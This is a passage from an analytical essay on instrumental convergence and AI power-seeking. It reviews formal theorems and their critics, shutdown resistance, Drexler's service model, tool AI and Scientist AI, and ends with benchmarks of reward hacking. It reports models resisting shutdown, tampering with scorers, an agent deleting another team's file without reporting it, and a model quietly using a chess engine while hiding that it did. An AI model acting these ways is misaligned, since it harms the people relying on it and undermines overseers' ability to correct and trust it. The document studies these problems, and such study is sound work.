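Several researchers have tried to prove a version of convergence mathematically. The best-known attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). Rohin Shah, a co-author, had denied that coherence theorems make goal-directed AI likely.

They model the world as a finite set of states. An agent's actions move it from state to state, and a reward function assigns each state a number. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

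Suppose an agent must go left or right. If it goes left, it is switched off permanently. If it goes right, it can choose any one of three other end states and stay there. We don't know its reward function, so we draw a reward for each of the four end states independently from the same distribution. An agent that cares about the long run should head for the end state with the highest reward. Each of the four is equally likely to be that state, and three lie to the right, so going right is optimal in three cases out of four.

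Going right also gives the agent more power in the paper's sense, which is roughly the best the agent can do from a given position, averaged over possible reward functions. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then on average the switched-off state is worth 1/2 and the best of the other three states is worth 3/4.

The general theorem doesn't require rewards to be drawn independently. Any four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and only 6 of these give the highest reward to being switched off. Turner and colleagues prove that, under certain symmetry conditions, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set of long-run options as favour the smaller. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions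 over the game's states therefore make staying alive optimal, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring.

More power is not always better, even in this model. In one example, an agent can go to a position from which it can reach three end states, or take a more direct route to only two of them. The first option gives the agent more power, but it is a detour unless the third end state is the best, so it is optimal only one time in three.

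The theorem is about optimal policies, and developers don't build AI by drawing a reward function at random and computing the optimal policy for it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal, that in most real tasks the agent can't observe the whole situation, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. A trained system may also come to pursue something other than what its trainers rewarded, just as humans came to pursue sweetness although evolution selected them for reproductive success. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold in more realistic cases, but they caution that they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power.

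Thorstad also points out that resisting shutdown is not the same as trying to disempower humanity. He adds that an agent that wanted to save the whales would also like to keep its options open. Finally, he notes that Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

He then uses the same counting method to reach the opposite result. Suppose we replace the switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep and which it can never leave. If there are 100 such states on the left and still three on the right, and we draw rewards as before, going left is optimal in 100 cases out of 103. If this counting predicts what an agent will do, we can make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If instead a sensible agent would see that one way of counting sheep is much like another,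 the number of end states is weak evidence about the original choice too. A defender could reply that a living agent's options differ in ways that goals might well be about, while sheep-counting states don't. That seems right to me as common sense, but it is a judgement about which goals are likely, and the theorem was supposed to make such a judgement unnecessary.

The remaining objection is that rearranging an agent's values may have nothing to do with how it acquired them. Thorstad would help an old lady across the street rather than rob her. Swapping the values he puts on those two outcomes would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes doesn't make him any more likely to have become a criminal.

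Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar added training to the model in 2023. They assumed that training fixes a system's behaviour in situations it has encountered, and that every reward function consistent with that behaviour is equally likely. The same sort of counting then implies that the system would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the assumption of equal likelihood is implausible. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will not steal an albino snake merely because they have never seen one, and current models also generalise from features of what they have seen. Still, a real chance to take power would be a more novel situation than an albino snake, and good behaviour in ordinary situations is only indirect evidence of how a system would behave in that one.

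### What random desires predict

Gallow accepts nearly all of the classic arguments' assumptions. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia, assumes she is perfectly rational, and treats her desires as a random draw from all possible desires. She is then equally likely to prefer either of any two options. But when she has more options, or makes a series of choices, three biases appear.

The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. A gamble's expected utility is an average over many outcomes, so it is usually middling, while a sure outcome is more likely to be the best or the worst option. The effect can be small. In one example, the probabilities of choosing each of three options are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

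Sia is also biased towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between prizes A and B, or change them so that she is certain to choose A. The three possible results are keeping her desires and getting A, keeping them and getting B, and changing them and getting A. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times in three. Her last bias is towards choices that leave her more choices later. If she can take today's prize or wait for one of many others, she will probably wait, because today's prize is unlikely to be the one she likes best.

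None of these biases is towards survival or resources as such. If Sia only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, building up resources first would delay her. She might even prefer repeated rounds of Russian roulette to quitting safely, since each round she survives gives her another choice. It is also unclear whether a world without people would offer her more choices, because other agents tend to force decisions on us. Even when a bias favours an act, the act may still be very unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

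In an online discussion of a draft, a reader objected that most agents with random desires would gain control of the world first and use it later. Gallow replied that there are more plans that begin with gaining power, which biases agents towards it, but that these plans also leave more to chance, which biases agents against it. He said he had no idea which bias was stronger.

Gallow's conclusion depends heavily on what Sia can care about. Her desires range over complete ways the world could go, including how she gets to a result, so she may dislike pausing her calculation of pi as much as she likes the extra digits the pause would bring. If we assume she cares mostly about results, the usual means look much more attractive. That is reasonable for a system that people train to get results, but Gallow's point is that we need some such assumption about its goals.

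Tarsney defends more of the original thesis. He measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. An agent in a weak position can give any one of them a 50% chance, and an agent in a strong position can give any one an 80% chance, with the remaining probability split evenly between the other two. Unless an agent is indifferent between all three outcomes, it will prefer the strong position whatever it wants, and will take some risk to get there. If it values the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0, the weak position is worth 0.625 and the strong one 0.85, so it would accept up to about a 26% risk of the worst outcome for a chance at the strong position.

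In practice, most actions open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no notion of power that is useful for almost any goal can rank every pair of options. So without knowing an agent's goals, we often can't say which option gives it more power. But this problem shrinks as the agent gets close to absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome it liked would have nothing to trade off, so convergence is most predictive in the case that the classic authors worried about.

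### Asking the machine to stop

In a paper on shutdown, Thorstad argues that the usefulness of self-preservation for many goals doesn't show that an agent would resist shutdown when carrying on would cause a catastrophe, because a catastrophe would itself ruin many goals. In a test of thirteen models, some kept working after being warned that the next step would shut them down, but Thorstad notes that nothing important was at stake and that clearer instructions mostly ended the resistance.

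Elliott Thornley, who also criticises coherence theorems, has a theorem about shutdown. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what will happen if its off button stays unpressed will reliably try to stop anyone from pressing it. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down changes the situation. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked. Likewise, an urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that respects human wishes will also be reluctant to ignore it. This reply works only if the agent cares about the harm or the wishes, as the dog presumably cares about Thorstad. An agent that cared about neither would treat the request as a warning that someone was about to press the button.

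One proposed remedy uses the preferential gaps that Thornley defended. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents in small grid worlds to have no preference between games of different lengths, so that they gain nothing by avoiding shutdown. Thorstad objects that this makes the agents less useful. If such an agent can lengthen its game from two moves to five and collect more coins, it still chooses between the short game and the long one at random, however many coins the long one offers. Whether the training is worthwhile despite this depends on how likely dangerous resistance to shutdown would be without it.

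### Two meanings of "intelligence"

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the classic argument is invalid because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that superintelligent AI would escape human control refers to general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it, but the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal refers to instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given goal.

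A superhuman Go program has plenty of instrumental intelligence, but it is harmless because it deals only with the board. To become dangerous, it would have to think about things outside the game, such as its power supply and its opponent. Müller and Cannon list thoughts that such a program is supposed to have, such as "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and others that it supposedly can't have, such as "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They see no reason why a mind that could have the first thought couldn't have the second. They admit that they could be wrong, and that badly designed instrumental AI might still do great damage.

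The mathematician Häggström answers in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser could consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, but its only standard of "better" is the number of paperclips. By that standard it should nearly always keep its present goal. It would change only in odd cases, for example if a stronger AI offered it a mountain of paperclips for switching and threatened to destroy every paperclip it could find if the maximiser refused.

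He also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from concluding that it is true. The Go program can consider whether killing everyone would be bad. If "bad" means fewer wins at Go, it will conclude that killing everyone would not be bad. If "bad" means more suffering, it may well agree that it would be, but carry on anyway because it does not care about suffering.

Häggström allows an exception if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and any agent that discovered them would be motivated to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Even if they are true, we might not be safe, since the true morality could require replacing humans with matter that feels more pleasure.

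I think Häggström shows that the argument is valid, but his answer suits a machine with one clear, fixed final goal, and he concedes that assuming such a goal is a bit circular. He suggests that humans change their goals because they have no clear view of what they ultimately want. AI systems with mixed and shifting aims might be like us. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler go further and argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. That would leave a paperclip maximiser free to give up paperclips, but it wouldn't give it any reason to take up human welfare instead.

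### Why indifference may be enough

Thorstad asks for an argument that a wide range of agents would seek catastrophic power, but premise 4 is only that some misaligned systems will. Suppose 100 developers each build a system that has a 1% chance of being willing to disempower humanity. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one system is willing is about 63%. In practice the chances would not be independent, because developers copy each other's methods. A willing system might also be unable to disempower humanity. Still, the criticism that most agents would not seek such power does not refute this version of the argument.

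The system would not need an unusual goal either. Thorstad refrains from robbing the bank because he cares about people and rules. If he lacked those concerns and had only an ordinary aim, such as paying off his mortgage, only the risk of getting caught would stop him. Gallow quotes Yudkowsky's aphorism to this effect, that the AI has no feelings about you either way but has other uses for your atoms. Tarsney's results also predict the most about indifferent systems with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

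This is the best reply to the critics, but it moves the dispute to whether training will produce indifferent systems, which convergence can't settle. Thorstad thinks systems that learn from so much human writing are unlikely to be that badly misaligned. The classic authors think a system can learn everything about human values without coming to share them. Tarsney isn't sure that alignment will be hard. He concludes only that, if agents tend to seek power by default, we shouldn't be extremely confident, before deploying one, that training has removed the tendency.

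Weakening the claim to "some" systems also makes premise 5 harder to defend. A few power-seeking systems would have to defeat humans who had many well-behaved systems on their side. Carlsmith's premise 3 would help, since misaligned systems won't be rare if they are much easier to build than aligned ones and look good enough to deploy. But Thorstad thinks the evidence for premise 3 is missing.

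## Services and tools as alternatives to a single agent

Instrumental convergence concerns agents with long-term goals, and some critics question whether anyone needs to build such agents. They think we could get most of the benefits of very capable AI from systems that finish a limited job and stop, or that only answer questions.

### Drexler's services

Drexler starts from the AI products people already use. Nearly all of them perform a task for someone, such as translating a page or recognising speech, and he calls them services. An AI service takes a request, works on it with limited time and computing power, and returns a result. He expects developers to keep adding services until they cover nearly every task people want done, many at a superhuman level. He calls this comprehensive AI services.

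The collection of services would be general even if no single service was. On Drexler's account, general intelligence is the ability to develop new abilities, and a service can do that too. If a client wants something that no existing service provides, development services can ask the client questions, suggest a design, build it and test it. In a 2018 talk, Drexler explained that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in "artificial general intelligence", but doesn't imply an agent. The model still includes agents, as one kind of product among many.

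Drexler thinks AI progress could accelerate just as much without the machine the classic arguments often imagined, which rewrites itself to become ever more intelligent. AI research consists of human tasks, such as designing chips, inventing training methods, writing benchmarks and searching for better network designs, so if AI can eventually automate every human task, it can automate AI research. None of these tasks requires a system that can do everything. Each improved tool would speed up work on the next, so progress would come in many small pieces, as the economist Robin Hanson also expects. People could set the objectives and monitor the results without taking part in every cycle, so supervision would not have to slow the research down.

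Drexler also separates learning from skill. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. An expert who could no longer form new memories would still be an expert. Developers can likewise train a system and then release copies that don't change, which lets them test the same version that customers will use.

Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Drexler's report illustrates the model with a superintelligent Google Translate, which would still be a translation app. It might need to know a great deal of chemistry, history and psychology, but if developers optimise it for both quality and efficiency, any computation spent on something other than translation counts against it. Drexler uses Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis to argue that even a superintelligent system could have the goal of translating one page quickly and efficiently, and that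 gathering resources would only get in the way.

Bostrom's agent kept recounting its 32 paperclips, but a service whose goal included saving computing time would have a reason to stop. This assumes that training produces the limited goal the developers intended. A translation service that learned a slightly different goal might not keep those limits. Still, Drexler is right that high intelligence alone doesn't lead to the convergent means.

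### A cancer treatment in five jobs

Soares used curing cancer as an example of a dangerous task to give a superintelligence, because the goal doesn't rule out stealing resources, building robotic laboratories in ways that harm the biosphere, or kidnapping people for experiments. Drexler replies that biomedical research consists of many tasks done by different people, including developing techniques, running experiments, modeling cells, allocating money, treating patients and enforcing regulations. He finds it hard to see why developers would train one system to do all of them as a single skill.

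Suppose a hospital asks for a new treatment for pancreatic cancer, and a search service reads the literature and returns the relevant findings. If its developers score it on whether experts find the results accurate and complete, considering the project's future doesn't help it score well. But even this service could acquire a long-range goal if they scored it on whether a cure eventually follows, because that would reward searches that steer the later work.

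Other services then suggest hypotheses, for example that blocking a certain protein will starve the tumour. Some people think a service needs goals of its own to do this kind of research well. A simpler danger is that the services will learn to be persuasive if developers score them on how many of their suggestions get funding. Simulation looks safer, because a simulator predicts how a molecule will behave in the body and developers can score each prediction against laboratory measurements.

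Trial design is harder to keep within bounds, because a trial lasts for years and affects real patients. The design service has to reason about whether patients will be alive in five years, but it can do that without trying to bring about any particular outcome. Drexler suggests a way of scoring advice that would help separate reasoning about outcomes from trying to cause them. Suppose a treatment plan would add ten months of life on average if doctors adopted it, and there is a 50% chance that they would adopt it after an honest description. If developers score the system on the months of life actually added, its expected score is 5. By playing down the side effects, the system might raise the chance of adoption to 90% and its expected score to 9. Suppose instead that developers score it on the results the plan would have *if* doctors adopted it. The expected score is then 10 however the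 system describes the plan, so it gains nothing by misleading doctors.

Drexler admits that competition could undo this. If customers choose whichever system gives the most appealing advice, appealing advice may win even when it is harmful, as already happens with news.

Finally, review services look for errors and predict which parts of the plan people would object to. Because a reviewer could have a stake in getting the drug approved, the hospital might want several reviewers from different developers. The law also requires people to approve the plan, and Drexler thinks AI could make their decisions better informed.

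None of the five services needs to have the goal of getting the hospital its treatment. But somebody has to decide which hypotheses to simulate, when to go back to the literature and how much to spend, and a long-range goal fits most naturally there. Drexler expects AI to take over much of this project management too, with people overseeing it, but a hospital in a hurry might be tempted to skip the human oversight.

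### Answers and moves

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had proposed a simpler alternative in 2012. His objection, later reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) seemed to neglect the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which is far better than he is at planning routes but has no goal for where he goes. It scores the possible routes and shows him the best one, and he can change the settings or ignore the suggestion.

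The essayist Gwern quotes more of Karnofsky's argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Tools and agents both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool explains the calculation to its user. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate these steps in nearly all modern software. Watson, the computer system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could instead have displayed its top candidate answers with a score for each. He thought we should picture general AI as a tool by default, and that such a tool could help so much with safety research that it would make earlier work irrelevant.

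One objection to using tools instead of agents is that a tool's answers also affect the world. In an online thread called *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, a participant imagined a system that has to find a cheap cure for a disease. It writes a report so horrifying that the patient who reads it kills himself, which eliminates the disease at no cost. The report harms the patient whether we call it an answer or an action.

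A commenter in the thread replied that such a system is an agent, because it chose its words for their effect on the reader. A tool would work out the answer separately from how to present it. This separation is close to Drexler's scoring rule and would help, but the protection would then come from how developers build and train the system rather than from calling it a tool. The commenter also conceded that as the definition of a tool became more specific, they could be less confident that almost all powerful AIs would fit it.

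Honest answers from a tool can also lead to agents. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan for achieving a goal makes good use of the available resources, and the most useful of these may be the AI itself, so the tool's best advice may be to let it act. Gwern adds that people check a tool less as they come to trust it. So many drivers follow Google Maps that its suggestions change the traffic.

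### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents the most detailed design for an AI that only answers questions. The system, called Scientist AI, has two parts. A world model produces theories that could explain the evidence and gives each a probability. An inference machine combines the theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true.

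For example, suppose several patients improved after taking a drug. There is a 70% probability that the drug works, in which case the next patient has a 60% chance of improving. There is a 30% probability that the earlier patients were just lucky, in which case the next one has a 10% chance. The inference machine should calculate the next patient's overall chance of improving as 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45. Using both theories instead of only the likelier one is meant to prevent overconfidence.

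Bengio and colleagues think that an AI is dangerous as an agent only if it combines intelligence, an ability to affect the world, and goals. Their proposed Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it would have no goals and very little ability to affect the world. They count a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, other things being equal. A chess program meets this definition because it prefers winning to losing. A program that learns only to match its probabilities to the evidence has no such preference, but it would acquire one if its developers gave double weight to one kind of answer.

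Given the evidence and the theories, each question has one correct probability, and training rewards only that answer. A fully trained system would therefore be unable to choose an answer for the effects it would have. More computing power should bring a system's answers closer to the correct probability. Bengio and colleagues contrast this with experiments in which current systems became more prone to deception as developers trained them with more computing power.

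A forecast can still influence what it predicts, as when voters hear who is likely to win an election. To prevent this, users could ask what would happen in an imagined world where Scientist AI doesn't exist or has no influence. Bengio and colleagues also want the system to separate what people write from what is true. If its data includes the claim that AI will never surpass humans, it should treat the claim as something a person wrote and estimate separately whether it is true.

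The guarantee applies only to a perfectly trained system. A real neural network will only approximate the correct probabilities, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, so its safety depends partly on the kinds of errors it makes. Their more modest short-term plan is to fine-tune an existing model to act as a guardrail, which would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action will cause harm and block the action if that probability is too high. In the longer term, they want to train a system from scratch so that it doesn't inherit the habits that current models learn from imitating people and pursuing rewards.

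Later papers treat Scientist AI as a design that has not yet been built. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls it the most holistic framework of its kind, but notes that most attempts to make AI safe by design either avoid neural networks or differ greatly from how developers train the leading models. *AI and World Models* (2026) proposes an extension called Engineer AI, which depends on Scientist AI being technically feasible. Engineer AI would design devices and prove that they are safe enough, and non-AI methods would check the proofs.

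### Joining the parts

A simple program could turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carrying out the answer, feeding back the result and asking again. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and propose using another copy of the system to block dangerous questions and answers. They add that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties.

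Services can also form an agent when joined together. Suppose the hospital connects its five services in a loop, with a simple program that keeps whichever plan leads to the most cures. The loop steers towards an outcome even if none of its parts does. Bensinger would count it as having a goal, because his definition allows a goal to emerge from several systems. Drexler grants that advanced services would make dangerous agents easier to build, and says that avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour needs further study. He hopes that by then people will have highly capable advisory and security services to protect them.

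In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an essay from around the end of 2025, Drexler suggests organising AI systems the way institutions organise large projects. Some systems would propose plans, people would choose among the plans with advice from other systems, and specialised systems would carry out limited tasks on limited budgets. He points out that humans sent spacecraft to the Moon even though nobody understood the whole project and no single agent controlled it.

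The example is less reassuring than Drexler suggests. The Moon programme as a whole pursued a distant goal for years and used enormous resources. It remained under control because politicians could cut its budget. They did, and the last planned landings never took place. A project divided into services can therefore still have a long-range goal as a whole. The division gives people more points at which they can see what is happening and stop it, but they have to be willing to accept the delay.

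### Why customers might prefer agents

Gwern thinks that tools often won't be adequate alternatives to agents. Customers want the money from a trade, rather than excellent advice about which share to buy for the next few microseconds. If human approval takes up half the time needed for each trade, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed of trading. As the software improves, the person accounts for a larger share of the delay and eventually of the mistakes. In "advanced chess", humans and programs played as teams. At first the humans improved on the programs' choices, but from around 2007, by Gwern's account, human errors increasingly decided games, even errors as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

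Drexler accepts that competition will push people to hand over fast decisions, such as those in missile defence and high-speed trading. He doesn't think this applies to strategy, because long-term plans seldom have to be chosen in seconds, and a system that could make excellent decisions could instead offer its users several excellent options. He expects senior decision makers to want to keep their authority. That is plausible for a country's defence policy, but a lot of commercial work falls between split-second decisions and high-level strategy. A company with thousands of routine software jobs a day may not need instant decisions, but it may not want to pay people to approve every step either.

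Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always choose not to act, so it should never do worse than a tool, provided it has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. It can also choose what to learn from. For example, a clinical trial that stops once the result is clear can often use a fraction of the patients needed for a trial with a fixed number of patients. Gwern applies the same reasoning to choices inside a neural network, such as which parts of a sentence to focus on when translating it.

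Gwern's argument stretches the idea of an agent a long way. Drexler's translator could decide which words to concentrate on without having any aim beyond the page. Language models got much of their ability from predicting text people had already written, and Bengio and colleagues say that a model trained only to do this is not goal-directed. Developers usually add goals afterwards by training the model to follow instructions and give answers that people like. Gwern's argument is stronger for the medical trial, where the choices affect the world and determine what there is to learn. He also notes that a model trained only to predict text can imitate an agent quite well, so training by prediction is not much of a safeguard.

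### What companies built

Gwern's economic prediction has held up well. By early 2025 the leading companies were focusing on general-purpose agents, as Bengio and colleagues noted with concern. By late 2026 companies were deploying general models as agents, often in large teams. In *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say companies are doing this because users want it. They also repeat their claim that AIs become more driven as training makes them more effective. But customer demand would explain the shift to agents even if that claim were false, so the shift is only weak evidence for it.

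Drexler argued in 2019 that general-purpose agents would offer no compelling value over services. He paid little attention to what people now call foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years later, says that his report gave the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy. In practice, a single model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. Drexler conceded in 2023 that this weakened his argument that general systems would be more complicated to build than services. He also said that general agents looked easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them.

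In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, published in June 2025, Drexler says he had no idea how strong and general language models could be. He maintains that his broader picture was right, because general models increasingly coordinate more specialised ones. His example is Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model uses 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. This resembles the hospital's cancer project, except that a model does much of the coordinating. Drexler warns that a model specialised in coordination could direct enormous AI resources while having few other abilities. His warning supports the worry about joining services together.

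Drexler expects costs to favour specialisation in the long run. The computation needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, the adjustable values inside it, multiplied by the amount of training data. Developers usually increase both together, so a model ten times as large needs about a hundred times as much computation. The computation for one model with 500 billion parameters could therefore train 100 models with 50 billion each. But an expert has to choose the data for each specialised model and check its results. Drexler says this is partly why companies found it easier to train one model on everything.

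Drexler's record as a forecaster is mixed. According to a comment on *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, he came last in an assessment of predictions that seven futurists made in 1995. He had expected that by 2026 doctors could revive frozen people and much of the economy would be outside the solar system. His 2019 model has done considerably better than those predictions.

| What Drexler expected in 2019 | What had happened by late 2026 |
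|---|---|
| AI automates AI research one task at a time | This held: AI does a growing share of the work |
| Developers train systems first and then release stable versions | This mostly held |
| Complex services combine many components | This held, but general models often coordinate them |
| Narrow, specialised systems supply most abilities | This was mostly wrong: general models supply many of them |
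| General-purpose agents add little of value | This was wrong about demand: companies compete to build them |

Drexler disputes that these agents are the kind the classic arguments describe. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he says that the workflows companies call "agentic" organise work on particular tasks, and that the systems don't pursue agendas of their own. In *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) argues that people expect AI systems to have such agendas because every intelligence we have known evolved. Organisms that failed to preserve themselves left no descendants, whereas developers select models for how well they perform tasks. He accepts that a system which persistently pursued an unlimited goal would tend to seek resources and protect itself, but denies that high capability requires such a goal.

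His distinction offers less reassurance as tasks get longer. A service that translates a page has almost no use for extra resources. An agent that spends weeks on a project, with a budget and other agents to direct, could use more money and more agents, and would have a reason to avoid interruption until it had finished. Even if it had no aims beyond the project, it could do serious harm in those weeks.

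## How alike current AI systems are in their aims and conduct

Drexler thinks today's agents carry out tasks without agendas of their own, while Yudkowsky and Soares think training AI systems to succeed makes them driven. Researchers can now test parts of both views on real systems. The leading models are also a good test of the claim that advanced systems are all one kind of agent, because developers build them in much the same way, and they should act alike if a shared design is enough to make systems do so. Developers first train a large neural network to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the network attempts tasks, a grader (often a program) scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely.

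### How often models cheat

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It shows how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

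| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, and much of the variation is within companies. Google's best and worst models are about 55 percentage points apart, while its best model is about 7 points behind OpenAI's best. Small gaps may be due to chance, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 4.1% and 62.8%.

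It is harder to tell why models from the same developer differ, because Gray Swan compares finished products, which differ in size, training tasks, graders and safety training at once. For both Google and Anthropic, the newer version cheats less, which suggests that developers can reduce cheating when they try. OpenAI's record suggests the same. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. Gray Swan later measured a cheating rate of 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol. The tests differ, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

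Other tests also find large differences. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 leading models long tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or altering the function that checks the work. One of the Claude models never took any. But the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found some cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. A model can also behave well in one respect and badly in another. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, on Gray Swan's test.

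Even a single model's conduct can depend on a few words. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told an earlier Astra model that the test would measure its own chess ability against a top program. The model had access to a chess engine and used it in all 20 attempts, winning 19 and drawing one. It never mentioned the engine in its final answer. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out for itself. In five further attempts, the model read the definition, did not use the engine and lost every game.

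Five attempts are few, but a system determined to win by any means would have found the engine as useful as before. Hoang's explanation is that the model had interpreted its ability as including its tools, which is understandable because OpenAI trained it to use them. A less charitable explanation is that the definition made cheating look more likely to lose it marks.

None of this directly contradicts the classic authors, who expected goals to vary but expected the relentless pursuit of them to be common. The low rates at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that very capable models can do well without breaking rules at every opportunity. But a model may also behave well because it recognises a test, so its conduct there is limited evidence about its aims. Højmark and colleagues found models that chose the user's preference over a grader's because they expected graders to reward that choice.

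### Stated preferences and erratic mistakes

One way to look for a language model's aims is to ask it to choose between outcomes. *Utility Engineering* does this many times and checks whether a single set of utilities can account for the answers. Cyclic preferences, for example, do not fit any set. If nearly all the answers fit, the researchers can then check whether the model also ranks lotteries by their expected utility.

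The main finding is that more capable models have more consistent preferences. This is roughly what we would expect from Grace's argument about waste, which does not depend on the coherence theorems. The researchers conclude that models are forming value systems, and that correcting outward behaviour may not be enough to steer them.

There are two reasons to doubt that conclusion. The answers are stated preferences, and a model that says it prefers an honest loss to a dishonest win might still cheat by using the chess engine. The consistency may also come from knowledge, since a more capable model is better at predicting what a sensible person would answer. It would give more consistent answers for that reason alone, whether or not it held the preferences it stated.

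A forced choice between two options also hides preferential gaps. If a model picks each option half the time, a fitted utility function will treat the two as equally good, whether the model is indifferent or has a preferential gap. Researchers would need to test whether slightly improving one option makes the model consistently choose it before they could say that the model's preferences are complete.

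Mistakes offer another way to look for aims, since a system that consistently pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same direction each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), a study from Anthropic, splits a model's error into a systematic part and an erratic part:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. One model always answers 14, so its bias is 4, its variance is 0, and its mean squared error is 16, all from bias. Another model answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half. Its average answer is correct, so its bias is 0, but its variance is 16. The two models have the same error, but only the first is consistently off in one direction. The study defines error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

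As models become more capable, their errors become less incoherent on easy tasks but tend to become more incoherent on hard ones. The trend on hard tasks fits Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 proposal that more intelligent entities tend to be less well described by a single goal. On this view, a very capable AI's failure on a hard task might look more like an industrial accident than a plot.

The finding is about the share of error that is erratic, though, not the amount. Suppose a weaker model has an error of 100, of which 40% is variance, and a stronger one has an error of 20, of which 60% is variance. The stronger model is more incoherent by this measure, but it has less of both kinds of error, with 12 rather than 40 erratic and 8 rather than 60 systematic.

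An erratic performer can also have a steady aim. A chess player who blunders in different ways in difficult positions still wants to win in all of them. Some of the incoherence is also easy to remove. The study finds that combining several attempts reduces it, as does letting models reason for longer. Averaging ten independent attempts by the model that answers 6 or 14 cuts the variance from 16 to 1.6, but averaging doesn't correct the model that always answers 14. Companies that run many copies of a model and combine their work may therefore get a system with fewer accidents but the same systematic faults.

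The two studies measure different things, so they don't really conflict. Models could become more consistent in the preferences they state while still failing erratically at tasks near the limit of their ability. Neither study shows what a model is trying to do when it succeeds.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

When a grader rewards exactly what a user wants, a model that tries to please the grader and one that tries to help the user behave the same way. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tell the two apart by changing what a model believes the grader rewards. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on this belief.

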